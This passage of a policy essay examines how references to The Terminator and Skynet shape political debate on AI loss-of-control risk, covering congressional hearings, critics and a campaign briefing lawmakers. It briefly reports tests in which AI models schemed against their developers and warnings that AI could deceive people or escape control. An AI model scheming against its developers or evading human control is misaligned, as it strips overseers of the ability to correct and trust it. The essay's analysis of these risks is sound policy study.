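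ITIF's comparison dismisses the warning much as a joke about Skynet would, by grouping it with past fears that proved unfounded. It is a good account of how a name can spread alarm, but it is incomplete as an argument about AI. Physicists could answer the black-hole fear specifically, because cosmic rays have been hitting the earth with more energy than the collider for billions of years. There has been no such natural test for superintelligence. Atkinson's call for safety research at the April 2026 roundtable was also a softer position than the comparison suggests.

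### Turning to nearer harms

Much more often, politicians concede that the danger in the film might be real and then say that something else matters more. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, did this in an interview with Politico in September 2023. "Yeah, I'm concerned about those existential things," he said of the idea that people would end up living in a "Terminator nightmare". But his complaint was about "immediacy", and he said most Americans did not realise that AI was already sorting job applications and choosing the advertisements on their phones. Politico published the remarks that December in an article, circulated as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, about the effective altruism movement's influence in Washington.

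Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, made the case more formally at a House hearing on 18 October 2023. She said the debate had become fixated on dramatic, speculative risks such as the end of civilisation. She wanted Congress to put bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation first, because these were risks to real people and not "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Politico quoted that phrase but left out a sentence from *Ranking Member Foushee Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (Foushee, 2023) that called the larger risks "legitimate subjects for research inquiry". With that sentence included, she sounds much closer to Booker and much less dismissive than the quotation alone suggests.

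Foushee addressed her statement to one of the hearing's chairmen, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Obernolte makes a similar argument that the biggest risk from AI is not an army of evil robots with red laser eyes, and the Press Herald noted that he had "said it many times". In the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that the robots come "out of the Terminator" and do not keep him up at night. He worries instead about AI that can get around privacy protections and piece together people's personal data. He told the Washington news station WTOP that the average American, asked about the worst that AI could do, would describe the plot of a "Terminator" movie (*Road to Responsible AI*, 2024).

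If we take Obernolte literally, he is denying something that few serious people believe, so a listener could agree with him entirely without having heard the argument about loss of control. But he is also ranking risks, which is a real position that he could defend without mentioning robots. According to the Press Herald, he puts privacy, competition between companies and AI's power to influence behaviour ahead of the "hypothetical notion" of AI ending humanity.

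Obernolte also told *The New York Times*, in a quotation that The New American reprinted, that people would be surprised how much time he spent explaining to colleagues that the chief dangers would not come from evil robots. This remark is more useful as evidence because it is a first-hand report about members of Congress, while most evidence about what people picture when they hear about AI concerns the public. It is still one man's anecdote, and he has some interest in showing that his colleagues need an expert. He said that legislators had to agree on the dangers before they regulated, so in his view the mistaken picture was a practical obstacle to making law.

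Obernolte and Booker both use the film to stand for other people's priorities, but they raise different concerns of their own. Obernolte leads with data privacy. Booker's examples were hiring and advertising, and Foushee listed equity and bias first. Vice President Kamala Harris had criticised the focus on existential risk in a speech in Britain that November, and Politico pointed out that she, Booker and Foushee are all Black. Safiya Noble, who studies technology and race at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Politico it was no surprise that members of the Congressional Black Caucus would lead on near-term harms, because most of those harms fall on Black communities.

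Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the effective altruists, told Politico that people who make the charge of distraction "are full of it" and that Washington could work on near-term and existential risks at once. Congress has limited time for hearings and votes, so Booker's concern about attention is reasonable. But neither he nor Foushee pointed to a bill on bias that had failed because legislators were busy with superintelligence.

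Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, has shifted considerably on AI risk. In April 2023 he helped introduce a bill to stop the Pentagon from letting an AI launch a nuclear weapon by itself. The bill would forbid the first mistake Skynet's creators make, although Politico's account of it does not mention the film. That autumn he told Politico he was not sure that AI posed the catastrophic threats campaigners described, and he wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition. By July 2026 he was sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act.

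### One exchange, from question to next topic

A witness brought up Skynet at a hearing of a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on 19 September 2023. The transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), records what happened before and after.

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican and the subcommittee's senior minority member, said at the start of the hearing that he was more "terrified" by AI than hopeful about it. He cited fears for humanity, national security and jobs, and did not mention any film. KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing* also quotes his remarks at an event the month before, where he said he had heard in a briefing that about 100 scientists could recreate the smallpox virus and that AI would raise the number to a million. That fear is about what people might do with AI that remains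 under their control.

Dewey Murdick, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, described superintelligence in his opening statement as systems that might one day act with some independence "across both digital and physical worlds". He said nobody knew how to build them, but that the government should fund research and watch for signs that this was changing. When the chair, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, later asked him about making AI fundamentally safe, he replied that AI systems should not have the kind of agency "that we see in movies".

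After the witnesses' opening statements and Hassan's questions, Romney said that if the hearing was meant to calm his nerves, it had failed. He said he understood about half of the recommendations, perhaps fewer. He asked who in government should take charge and then, "How much time do we have to do it?"

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies drew laughter when he apologised that the witnesses' solutions had not been adequate. He then compared AI with electricity, which caused fires and deaths until companies and governments made it safe. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, said that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that no part of government had clear authority to stop anyone from releasing an AI that was predictably going to get millions of people killed.

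Murdick, who answered last, recommended collecting reports of AI incidents, training auditors and checking which powers agencies already had. Returning to Romney's question about time, he said there was none to spare in gathering information on present harms. But he said "I think we got some time there" about "things like Skynet", by which he meant a very powerful system working across the physical and digital worlds. He immediately added that he was not trying to minimise the threat and that the practical steps had to start long before it arrived.

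Hassan thanked him for what she called a great overview and said she wanted to concentrate on particular risks so that senators could decide what to work on first. She next asked about drones. Allen told her that many American defences jammed the radio link between a drone and its operator, and that both sides in Ukraine were responding with more autonomous drones that had no link to jam. The senators then discussed quantum computers and the meaning of "responsible AI". Romney said he had already taken more than his share of time when Hassan offered him another turn.

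In ranking threats by urgency, Murdick used "Skynet" as shorthand for something he had defined properly half an hour earlier. No senator laughed at the name or took it up. Hassan then changed the subject, but she had a list of questions, the turn had come back to her, and Murdick had just told her that this was the least urgent threat. Her change of subject is therefore weak evidence that the film reference made the matter seem less serious. The nickname may equally have helped Romney, who had admitted to being lost, follow the one part of the answer that dealt with superintelligence. The transcript doesn't show whether it had either effect.

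Reporters ignored the Skynet remark too. KSL's story quoted Romney's question about time and gave Allen's and Alstott's answers. Politico cited the hearing as evidence that Congress was receptive to people who predict an AI apocalypse, and noted that RAND and Murdick's centre had links to a foundation that funds effective altruist causes. But Murdick brought up Skynet to say that it was less urgent than other problems.

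### Warning with science fiction, and without it

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, openly used science fiction as a warning in a statement to the House science committee in May 2019. In *Engineered Intelligence*, Sherman (2019) quoted the futurist Christine Peterson, who argued that if a description of the world a generation from now does not sound like a science-fiction film, it must be wrong. Sherman concluded that people were going to live in such a film and "we just don't know which one". This argument presents a warning's resemblance to science fiction as a strength rather than an embarrassment. But even if every accurate forecast sounds like science fiction, it does not follow that any particular piece of science fiction is an accurate forecast.

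Blumenthal has tended to raise the comparison in order to reject it. At the hearing with Altman in May 2023, he said that AI was no longer science fiction, then named the loss of jobs as perhaps the biggest nightmare, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). At the next hearing, in July, he said that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that the "science-fiction image" of an intelligent device out of control was what held people's attention, according to a *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), quotes him as saying that "the future is not science fiction or fantasy".

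In September 2024, Blumenthal said AGI was "very far from science fiction". He also warned that a machine as clever as a person could deceive and manipulate people and have "a mind of its own" in war (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He had made the same denial about unemployment sixteen months earlier, but the dangers he described in 2024 were much closer to Skynet.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified at the July 2023 hearing and mentioned the films only in a footnote to his written testimony. Russell (2023) explained that sentience is not among the qualities that matter when people compare machines with humans, and that AI researchers have little to say about it. He named *The Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and a recent *Mission: Impossible* as films that give a different impression. He evidently expected some readers to have these films in mind.

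At a June 2025 House hearing on competition with China, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". This account comes from Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whose posts appear in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. In the hearing transcript (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), an opening speaker called AI the defining strategic asset of the century and promoted a bill to track advanced chips.

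Members still had a serious discussion despite the clip. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu, asked about the surprises that could follow if AI automated research. Mowshowitz thought the members were still too preoccupied with beating China but counted Moran's question as progress. Wildeford's summary, which also appears in the LessWrong version of *Congress Asks Better Questions*, listed three main challenges that emerged from the hearing, including the danger that any country building superintelligence could lose control of it. Moran might have asked his question without the clip, so the question doesn't show whether the clip helped or hurt the discussion.

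Three months later another House subcommittee discussed loss of control at some length, and nobody mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. According to the transcript (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025), the chairwoman, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, asked Hammond to define the "singularity". He said it could mean a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, or the moment when AI systems can build their own successors. Mace asked what worried him most about reaching it. "That we lose control in some manner," he said, either of the AI systems or of powerful capabilities as they spread. In response, Mace imagined an AI that could "hack every system, every grid everywhere all at the same time", which is close to what Skynet does in the third film.

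Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out a 1965 prediction by the British mathematician I. J. Good that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He stopped before the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good went on to say that this point was seldom made outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings told the members that she was far more sceptical about AGI and existential threats. She said she did not believe "we will have robots bossing us around yet", and Burlison agreed with her.

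Hammond told the subcommittee in his opening statement that some people dismissed superintelligence as "science fiction or marketing hype", but that the leaders of the AI companies were "deadly serious" about building it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point at the September 2024 hearing. She told senators that policy conversations often treated human-level AI as "either science fiction or marketing", but that several companies were pursuing it as an entirely serious goal. Both witnesses used part of their few minutes to answer the science fiction charge before anyone at the hearing had made it.

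## How could the association discredit a speaker?

Hammond and Toner presumably expected the science fiction charge to hurt them, since they used part of a short opening statement to address it. Speakers like them can't avoid the association just by not mentioning the film. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalled in Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that when the group first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

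A listener who associates a warning about AI with *The Terminator* may treat it as entertainment, or suspect that the speaker took it from a film. An opponent may rebut the film instead of the argument. An official who finds the argument convincing may keep quiet for fear of ridicule. Examples of most of these are easy to find, but showing that the association made a speaker lose support is much harder, because people who dismiss the warning usually have other reasons as well.

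### A warning treated as entertainment

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that people treat discussions of AI as entertainment, much as they would a film. More than half the time when he raised advanced AI, he said, people first responded by mentioning the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* He thought such questions created "a general atmosphere of entertainment", in which people ask for a speaker's vision of the future and forget to ask for reasons.

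In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence "nonsense with no basis in fact". He attributed its appeal partly to the films that followed the first atomic bombs, such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, and partly to the larger audience that a scary story attracts.

But Lewis also had a list of failed predictions about famine, overpopulation and peak oil, and he would probably have rejected the warning without the Terminator films. (One item on the list is doubtful. Lewis compared a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with 7 million deaths from Covid-19, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.) His article is direct evidence that critics group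 the warning with entertainment, but it does little to show that this changes anyone's mind.

A question that mentions Skynet can still get a serious answer. In 2025, an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, adding that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would not pause too. The exchange appears in Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.

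### The suspicion that the idea came from a film

Matthew Green, a cryptography expert, divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner quotes the remark in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* and tries to answer it.

Green's joke is about where the speaker got the belief. That matters to a listener who can't judge the technical argument and has to rely on the speaker's judgement, since someone who learned about AI from a film has no more authority than anyone else who saw it. It matters much less to a listener who can check the argument. The suspicion that the concern came from films is also mostly wrong historically. I. J. Good published his condition about docile machines 19 years before *The Terminator*, and a House of Lords Library briefing dates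 concern about loss of control to the early days of computer science.

Drezner, who studies international politics, has another explanation for the film references. He suggests that experts and citizens reach for vivid fictional examples because history has few examples of a new technology that could end the world. He cites a *Financial Times* essay by the investor Ian Hogarth that compared advanced AI with real laboratory work on dangerous viruses and also mentioned *Jurassic Park*. A speaker may pick a film because the audience knows it, even if the film isn't what first made the speaker worry.

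Joe Biden signed a sweeping executive order on AI in October 2023. The Associated Press reported that at Camp David he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that his aide Bruce Reed said the film would have given him plenty more to worry about if he hadn't already been concerned. A Fox News opinion writer presented this as a prominent example of basing policy on fiction. Reed's remark shows at most that the film added to Biden's worries.

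The same writer accused Blumenthal of having "equated fiction with fact" in July 2023, when Blumenthal had said that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy". Blumenthal was denying the resemblance to fiction, so a speaker can apparently draw this accusation by rejecting the comparison. This is direct evidence that critics make the accusation, but it is unclear whether the accusation discredits the speaker. The piece could not have stopped Biden's order, because he had signed it before the piece appeared.

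### An opponent who answers the film

Yudkowsky wrote that someone who wanted to corrupt the debate would do well to force everyone "to start out by refuting *Terminator*". The film is easy to refute, and an audience may not notice that the speaker's argument about AI risk has not been refuted.

Matthew Yglesias discussed an example from the BBC in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. The BBC article compared the film's effect on views of AI with the effect of *Jaws* on views of sharks. It quoted Edward Grefenstette, a Facebook researcher, who said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". It added that AI could play board games and recognise faces but was a long way from controlling a body. Yglesias called the point about bodies a red herring, because Skynet does its damage by launching missiles, which a computer can obviously do. He accepted the BBC's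 other point, that a program built for one task is very different from a general intelligence. He thought the open question was whether a machine could learn as fast as Skynet does.

The Heritage Foundation's *AI Robopocalypse* was about a planned Steven Spielberg film. Its writer told readers that they were "no more likely to be menaced by machines than by vampires" before turning to Elon Musk's warning about existential risk. The writer did complain that such films avoid the real question of whether the fiction could come true, but only after making the vampire comparison.

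Critics sometimes respond to hypothetical hearings. In *Why Academic Debates About AI Mislead Lawmakers—and the Public*, Frazier imagines a senator gravely asking whether AI might "wake up" and take over the world, followed by headlines about a robot threat. Frazier wants lawmakers to deal with practical problems instead. At real hearings, Romney and Mace asked more sensible questions about who should take charge and what a witness meant by "singularity".

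This is the best documented route, and Trump's denial about robots and Obernolte's about red laser eyes have the same effect whether or not they intended it. The speaker also has to use some of the available time explaining what they don't believe. None of these examples shows how many listeners mistook a rebuttal of the film for a rebuttal of the warning.

### Losing the meeting

Skluug argued that in an honest discussion, people should care about whether the comparison is true, not how it will sound. A reader called Mauricio objected that much communication happens before any such discussion, with "busy people who have to quickly decide" whether to engage with an idea at all. If the idea looks silly to them, the speaker never gets a meeting to explain it.

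Skluug replied that the comparison might attract some audiences as well as repel others. Mauricio agreed but thought it would mostly repel policy staff and machine-learning engineers, because their jobs select for practical interests. He added that people might assume the speaker was worried because of a film.

Mauricio was right about how little time these people have. Leticia García Martínez works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. She judged that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. A staffer in such an office may look foolish for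 passing on a bad warning but loses nothing in the short term by ignoring a sound one, so it makes sense for the staffer to reject warnings quickly, even if doing so is bad for the country.

The claim that the film triggers the rejection has less support. Two readers of skluug's post gave different impressions. One called the film's silliness a serious obstacle in academia and policy, while the other said that in his experience the comparison usually didn't make the risk seem less plausible. García Martínez found that unsolicited approaches worked better than she had expected, so the subject alone did not put off everyone she approached.

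Skluug also doubted that denying the likeness would help. People find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity, and a speaker who is worried about extinction still has to say that this could happen. A listener who hears "it's nothing like *The Terminator*" and then a story very like *The Terminator* may suspect the speaker of hiding something. If skluug is right, much of the damage that people blame on the film comes from the claim that AI could exterminate humanity, and not mentioning the film would undo little of it.

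### Officials who fear ridicule

ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a public statement whose first sentence mentions the risk of extinction from AI. The group tried it out on staff and members of Parliament, who all gave the same answer: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement.

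The first few officials were the hardest to win, and García Martínez says they saw more risk in taking a stance. Progress was steady up to about 40 or 50 names and then sped up. A fear of standing out would explain this pattern, since each new name makes the next less conspicuous. But García Martínez also gives other reasons: she had improved her explanation, supporters were introducing her to colleagues, constituents were writing in, and AI was causing more visible harm.

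García Martínez's experience is direct evidence that people in Parliament expected their colleagues to avoid the warning, and that they were wrong about at least 100 of them. But they objected to the word "extinction", and she does not report that anyone mentioned a film. Her experience is therefore better evidence about the giggle factor in general than about the association with *The Terminator*.

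American evidence is thinner. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said in 2025 that members of Congress had praised the book in private but that none would yet endorse it publicly. Fear of ridicule would explain that, but so would reluctance to endorse any book or disagreement with its bleak conclusion. National security professionals were more willing to endorse it. Soares and Yudkowsky approached seven, and five gave strong praise. Shanahan, the general who had told senators that the military was far from Skynet, gave a qualified statement.

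Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could wipe people out, possibly starting in as little as three years. The advocates were more embarrassed by the subject that evening than the politician was. Soares wants advocates to be blunter and had a book to sell, so he had reason to remember evenings that support his case.

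Officials have reason to fear mockery. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* likened fears about AI, including its use to make biological weapons, to the seventeenth-century fear of witches, and noted that many elites and experts had endorsed that fear too. The comparison is awkward for any legislator who relies mainly on a list of distinguished scientists to support their case.

### Is resemblance to a film evidence of anything?

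Yudkowsky called the underlying mistake generalising from fictional evidence, which means drawing conclusions about the real world from things a writer made up. He argued that even careful science fiction is a bad guide, partly because writers choose what makes a good story. He quoted Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films about humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, which may be much more probable than heroes defeating robot warriors but "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

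A fiction writer also has to commit to one version of events. To show what a forecast would look like as a story, Yudkowsky invented a space adventurer who carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a mysterious black disc with 45 percent. A whole novel like that would be unreadable, but anyone thinking seriously about the future has to keep several possibilities open.

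He used bits of evidence to explain the problem with starting from a film. Each bit halves the number of possibilities. If the future could go in 2 to the power of 100 different ways, and *The Matrix* is one of them, it takes 98 bits to narrow the field to four candidates and only two more to pick the right one. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find out which possibilities deserve attention, and somebody who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step.

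Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that glimpsing a single word could strongly influence people's probability estimates, and he wondered what a two-hour film might do. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several of the best-known results on this kind of influence, called priming, so this part of the essay is less convincing now.

Evidence should make someone more confident in a claim only if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. Cameron had the same reasons to make *The Terminator* in 1984 whether or not people would be able to control advanced AI decades later. So a senator who put the chance of losing control of AI at 10 percent before watching the film should still put it at 10 percent afterwards.

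A senator who hears the warning about AI, puts the chance that it is right at 10 percent and then notices that it sounds like Skynet should still put the chance at 10 percent, because the film would exist whether or not the warning was right. *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* gave nobody a reason to doubt that objects from space can hit the earth. People are right to disbelieve in vampires because nothing known about corpses would let them rise and attack people, regardless of how many vampire films there are. To dismiss the warning about AI on similar grounds, a critic has to find a flaw in the argument, as LeCun and Zador tried to do.

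A listener who knows nothing about a claim except that it sounds like a film can reasonably be a little more suspicious of it, because some people do repeat what they have seen on screen. That suspicion should fade once the speaker gives reasons the listener can check.

### Does fiction push policy towards overreaction?

Some critics think the films give people who warn about AI an unearned advantage. An article in the *Santa Clara High Technology Law Journal* makes this argument against an industry pause on advanced AI, a legal moratorium, and a federal agency that would license advanced systems. It argues that films and television have shown computers and robots rebelling and killing for decades, and that social science research indicates such stories encourage audiences to view AI negatively. A pause or moratorium adopted under the influence of such stories could be hard to lift because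 of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer existing arrangements. Licensing could stifle innovation and make the country less competitive. The article therefore recommends that policymakers account for fiction's distorting influence before they decide.

The films' influence on policy matters because of status quo bias. A rule made out of fear may stay in force long after the fear has faded, even for years after anyone remembers why it was made.

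Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours light regulation of technology, adds the concern that some inventions will never arrive. In Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022), he quotes John Jordan, a business professor who wrote a book on robots, as saying that no other technology had been "so widely described and explored" before it went on sale. Thierer fears rules that presume an innovation harmful until it is proven safe. He also fears that fewer people will enter the field, and points to an account of how careers in nuclear physics collapsed after the public turned against nuclear power.

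The Fox News writer asked policymakers to keep fictional AI out of Congress and the state capitols, and likened the difference in ability between fictional and real AI to that between a teddy bear and a grizzly. The writer cited an estimate that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and warned that laws against science fiction scenarios would put such benefits at risk. ITIF had given similar advice in a lighter tone in 2016, when it proposed an Academy Award for the best "techno-pocalypse" so that people could celebrate the films without being frightened by them.

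Official documents sometimes refer to fiction. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics opened by mentioning Frankenstein's monster and Karel Čapek, the playwright whose work introduced the word "robot". But a reference in a preamble doesn't show that the rules would have been different without it. Good Authority describes a survey experiment on science fiction and the debate over banning autonomous weapons, but a shift in opinion doesn't necessarily lead to a law. If the films strongly influenced legislators, there would probably be more regulation by now, yet in September 2026, 42 years after the first Terminator film, a single senator could still block a kill-switch bill.

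Thierer's argument also relied on a forecast that the vast majority of experts saw no possibility of machines matching human knowledge "any time soon—or perhaps ever". City Journal likewise attacked licensing and limits on computing power, arguing that progress in AI was slowing. Progress has instead been very fast, so anyone who makes the argument about fiction today can't use slow progress to support it.

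Other stories may distort policy in the opposite direction. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine agrees that officials who lack expertise fall back on familiar narratives, but her main example is the Cold War. After a Google program beat champions at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, commentators called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into starting a space race. Boine argues that this comparison made export controls feel natural and cooperation on AI safety seem naive. She can't prove that officials would have acted differently without it, and the case against science fiction has the same weakness. Still, a legislator who corrects for the influence of *The Terminator* but not for that of the Sputnik story will end up with a new bias.

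Banning film references would not make officials neutral about machines. Perault and Woods (2024) cite extensive research showing that people are biased against algorithms, and they worry that policymakers share this bias.

### A case for regulation that needs no film

Supporters of regulation can answer the charge with evidence that doesn't depend on films. García Martínez cites the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She also cites the International AI Safety Report and a speech at the 2025 Munich Security Conference by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". She also describes tests in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions.

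She argues that AI should be regulated to standards comparable to those in other high-risk industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load before anyone drives over it, and drug companies and aircraft makers face similar demands. A critic can reply, without reference to science fiction, that those standards are excessive or that AI is too different. The second reply has some force, because engineers know what load a bridge must carry, but nobody has an equivalent figure for an AI system.

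Tests that other researchers can repeat answer the suspicion about films better than the judgement of scientists and ministers does. Scientists and ministers watch films too, so a determined critic could say that their judgement is as distorted as everyone else's. The evidence also has limits. The House of Lords Library, drawing on expert sources, described ways people could lose control of AI but called the likelihood and impact uncertain.

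None of this refutes the law article's point about status quo bias. A moratorium might outlast its purpose even if its supporters had relied only on test results and never heard of Skynet. Supporters could address this objection by writing an expiry date into the law, or by stating in advance what a developer must show before resuming work.

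## How could a film make the issue easier to grasp?

Advocates who reject the comparison with *The Terminator* may be giving up a useful way to explain the risk, since almost everyone they brief already knows a story in which a machine fights back when its operators try to switch it off. Skluug asked why a speaker would begin by telling listeners that their frame of reference is wrong, which leaves them feeling stupid and uncertain.

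In a reply to skluug's post, Aryeh Englander described explaining AI risk to people who immediately thought of the Terminator. He said most of them easily separated the time travel and humanoid robots from the worry about a machine with the wrong aims, especially if he pointed out the differences straight away. He found that the film made the risk feel more real and frightening to them, and that without it the subject often seemed like a curious thought experiment. Englander also admitted that he used to complain that Skynet was nothing like the real concern, before he saw *Terminator 2* and was embarrassed to find the plot fairly close. This is one man's memory of his own conversations, and he did not say whether any were with officials.

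The film also conveys how much is at stake. When Kelsey Piper rejected the Terminator comparison on a podcast, she offered the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better one. Legislators know how to tax, sue and regulate a tobacco company, but nobody who hears "Philip Morris" will guess that the speaker is worried about human extinction. Skluug thought it was most important to convey that the danger matters a great deal, and mentioning a famous film in which machines nearly wipe out humanity does that in a few words.

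A legislator convinced by a briefing then has to explain it to staff, colleagues and voters who weren't there. Skluug made a similar point about parties, where nobody can explain instrumental convergence to every new acquaintance, so everyone needs a rough version, which will inevitably sound like science fiction. The plot of *Terminator* provides one that takes a few seconds to say: "The army built a computer to run its defences, and it attacked when they tried to unplug it." But the next person may shorten it to "robots". Campaigners can avoid this by making their own film, as opponents of autonomous weapons did with *Slaughterbots*.

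Skluug admitted that much of this was speculation, and that public interest in climate change came after experts agreed about it. Cases where a film is said to have influenced officials are a better guide, but they need checking because people tend to exaggerate good stories about presidents and films.

### WarGames and the 1984 directive on computer security

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into the main computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He nearly starts a third world war because he thinks he has found a new game. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* ranks the film among the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

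*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. On 8 June, he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Russians. He asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail, then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications.

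This account comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan, who based it on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library (*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, 2016). Many other writers have repeated it, but those who describe the meeting usually rely on him, as MEL Magazine did in its history of the film, so their retellings add little support. The date of the screening has separate support, because The War Zone links it to the Reagan Library's list of films the president watched.

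Kaplan says the president's question set off the studies that led to the directive, but he also gives the best reasons not to credit the film alone. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at RAND, had written a paper warning that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network and roam through it. While working on their script in 1980, the *WarGames* screenwriters asked Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software, whether a teenager could really reach a military computer by telephone. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Ware said the computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but some officers wanted to work from home at weekends and left a port open. The expert who had first raised the alarm therefore supported the most realistic part of the plot, and his warning reached the president through the film after his paper had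 failed to.

Vessey could answer within a week because he asked Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he reasoned that other countries could do the same to American ones.

Government papers from the time complicate the story further. On 7 September 1983 a CIA official sent a colleague an early draft of the directive, filed as the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The NSA had prepared the draft. In his covering note, the official explained that a member of the National Security Council staff had set up a small working group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question.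 The official wrote that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and he did not mention the film. Another CIA paper, which compares the two policies, confirms that the 1977 directive did not specifically address computers.

The dates fit Kaplan's account. Within three months of the president asking about a break-in to a military computer, his staff were adding computers to a policy that had mainly been about intercepted messages. But the NSA had its own reason to want computers included, since the draft gave it a much larger role. The CIA objected to that role, and its deputy director got computers removed. By early February 1984 the NSA had written another draft, which according to CIA notes contained "all the things we were against in the earlier version." The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems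 Security* (1984), covers computers and makes the NSA's director the "national manager" for their security. Reagan's interest in the film seems not to have been enough to decide the matter, since the agencies were still fighting over the central point eight months later.

In Congress, a House subcommittee published a report on computer security and privacy in April 1984, according to testimony the following year by GAO, Congress's audit office. In the summary of *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), GAO judged the directive broadly consistent with the subcommittee's recommendations. The film may have had some influence on Congress too, because legislators watched clips from it at hearings on computer security, according to BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*.

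*WarGames* got the president's attention, and it may well have sped up and broadened a policy revision that officials would have had reason to make anyway. It did not supply the analysis or determine what the revision said, and its effect did not last. The directive, NSDD-145, put a spy agency in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's, and Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, got Congress to pass a law overriding it. Kaplan writes that the issue then vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years, and that when it came back, senior officials who had never heard of NSDD-145 were shocked to learn how vulnerable the country was.

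### Deep Impact, Armageddon and the search for asteroids

Skluug's example of a useful film came from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Ord told the story in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, shortly before his book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020.

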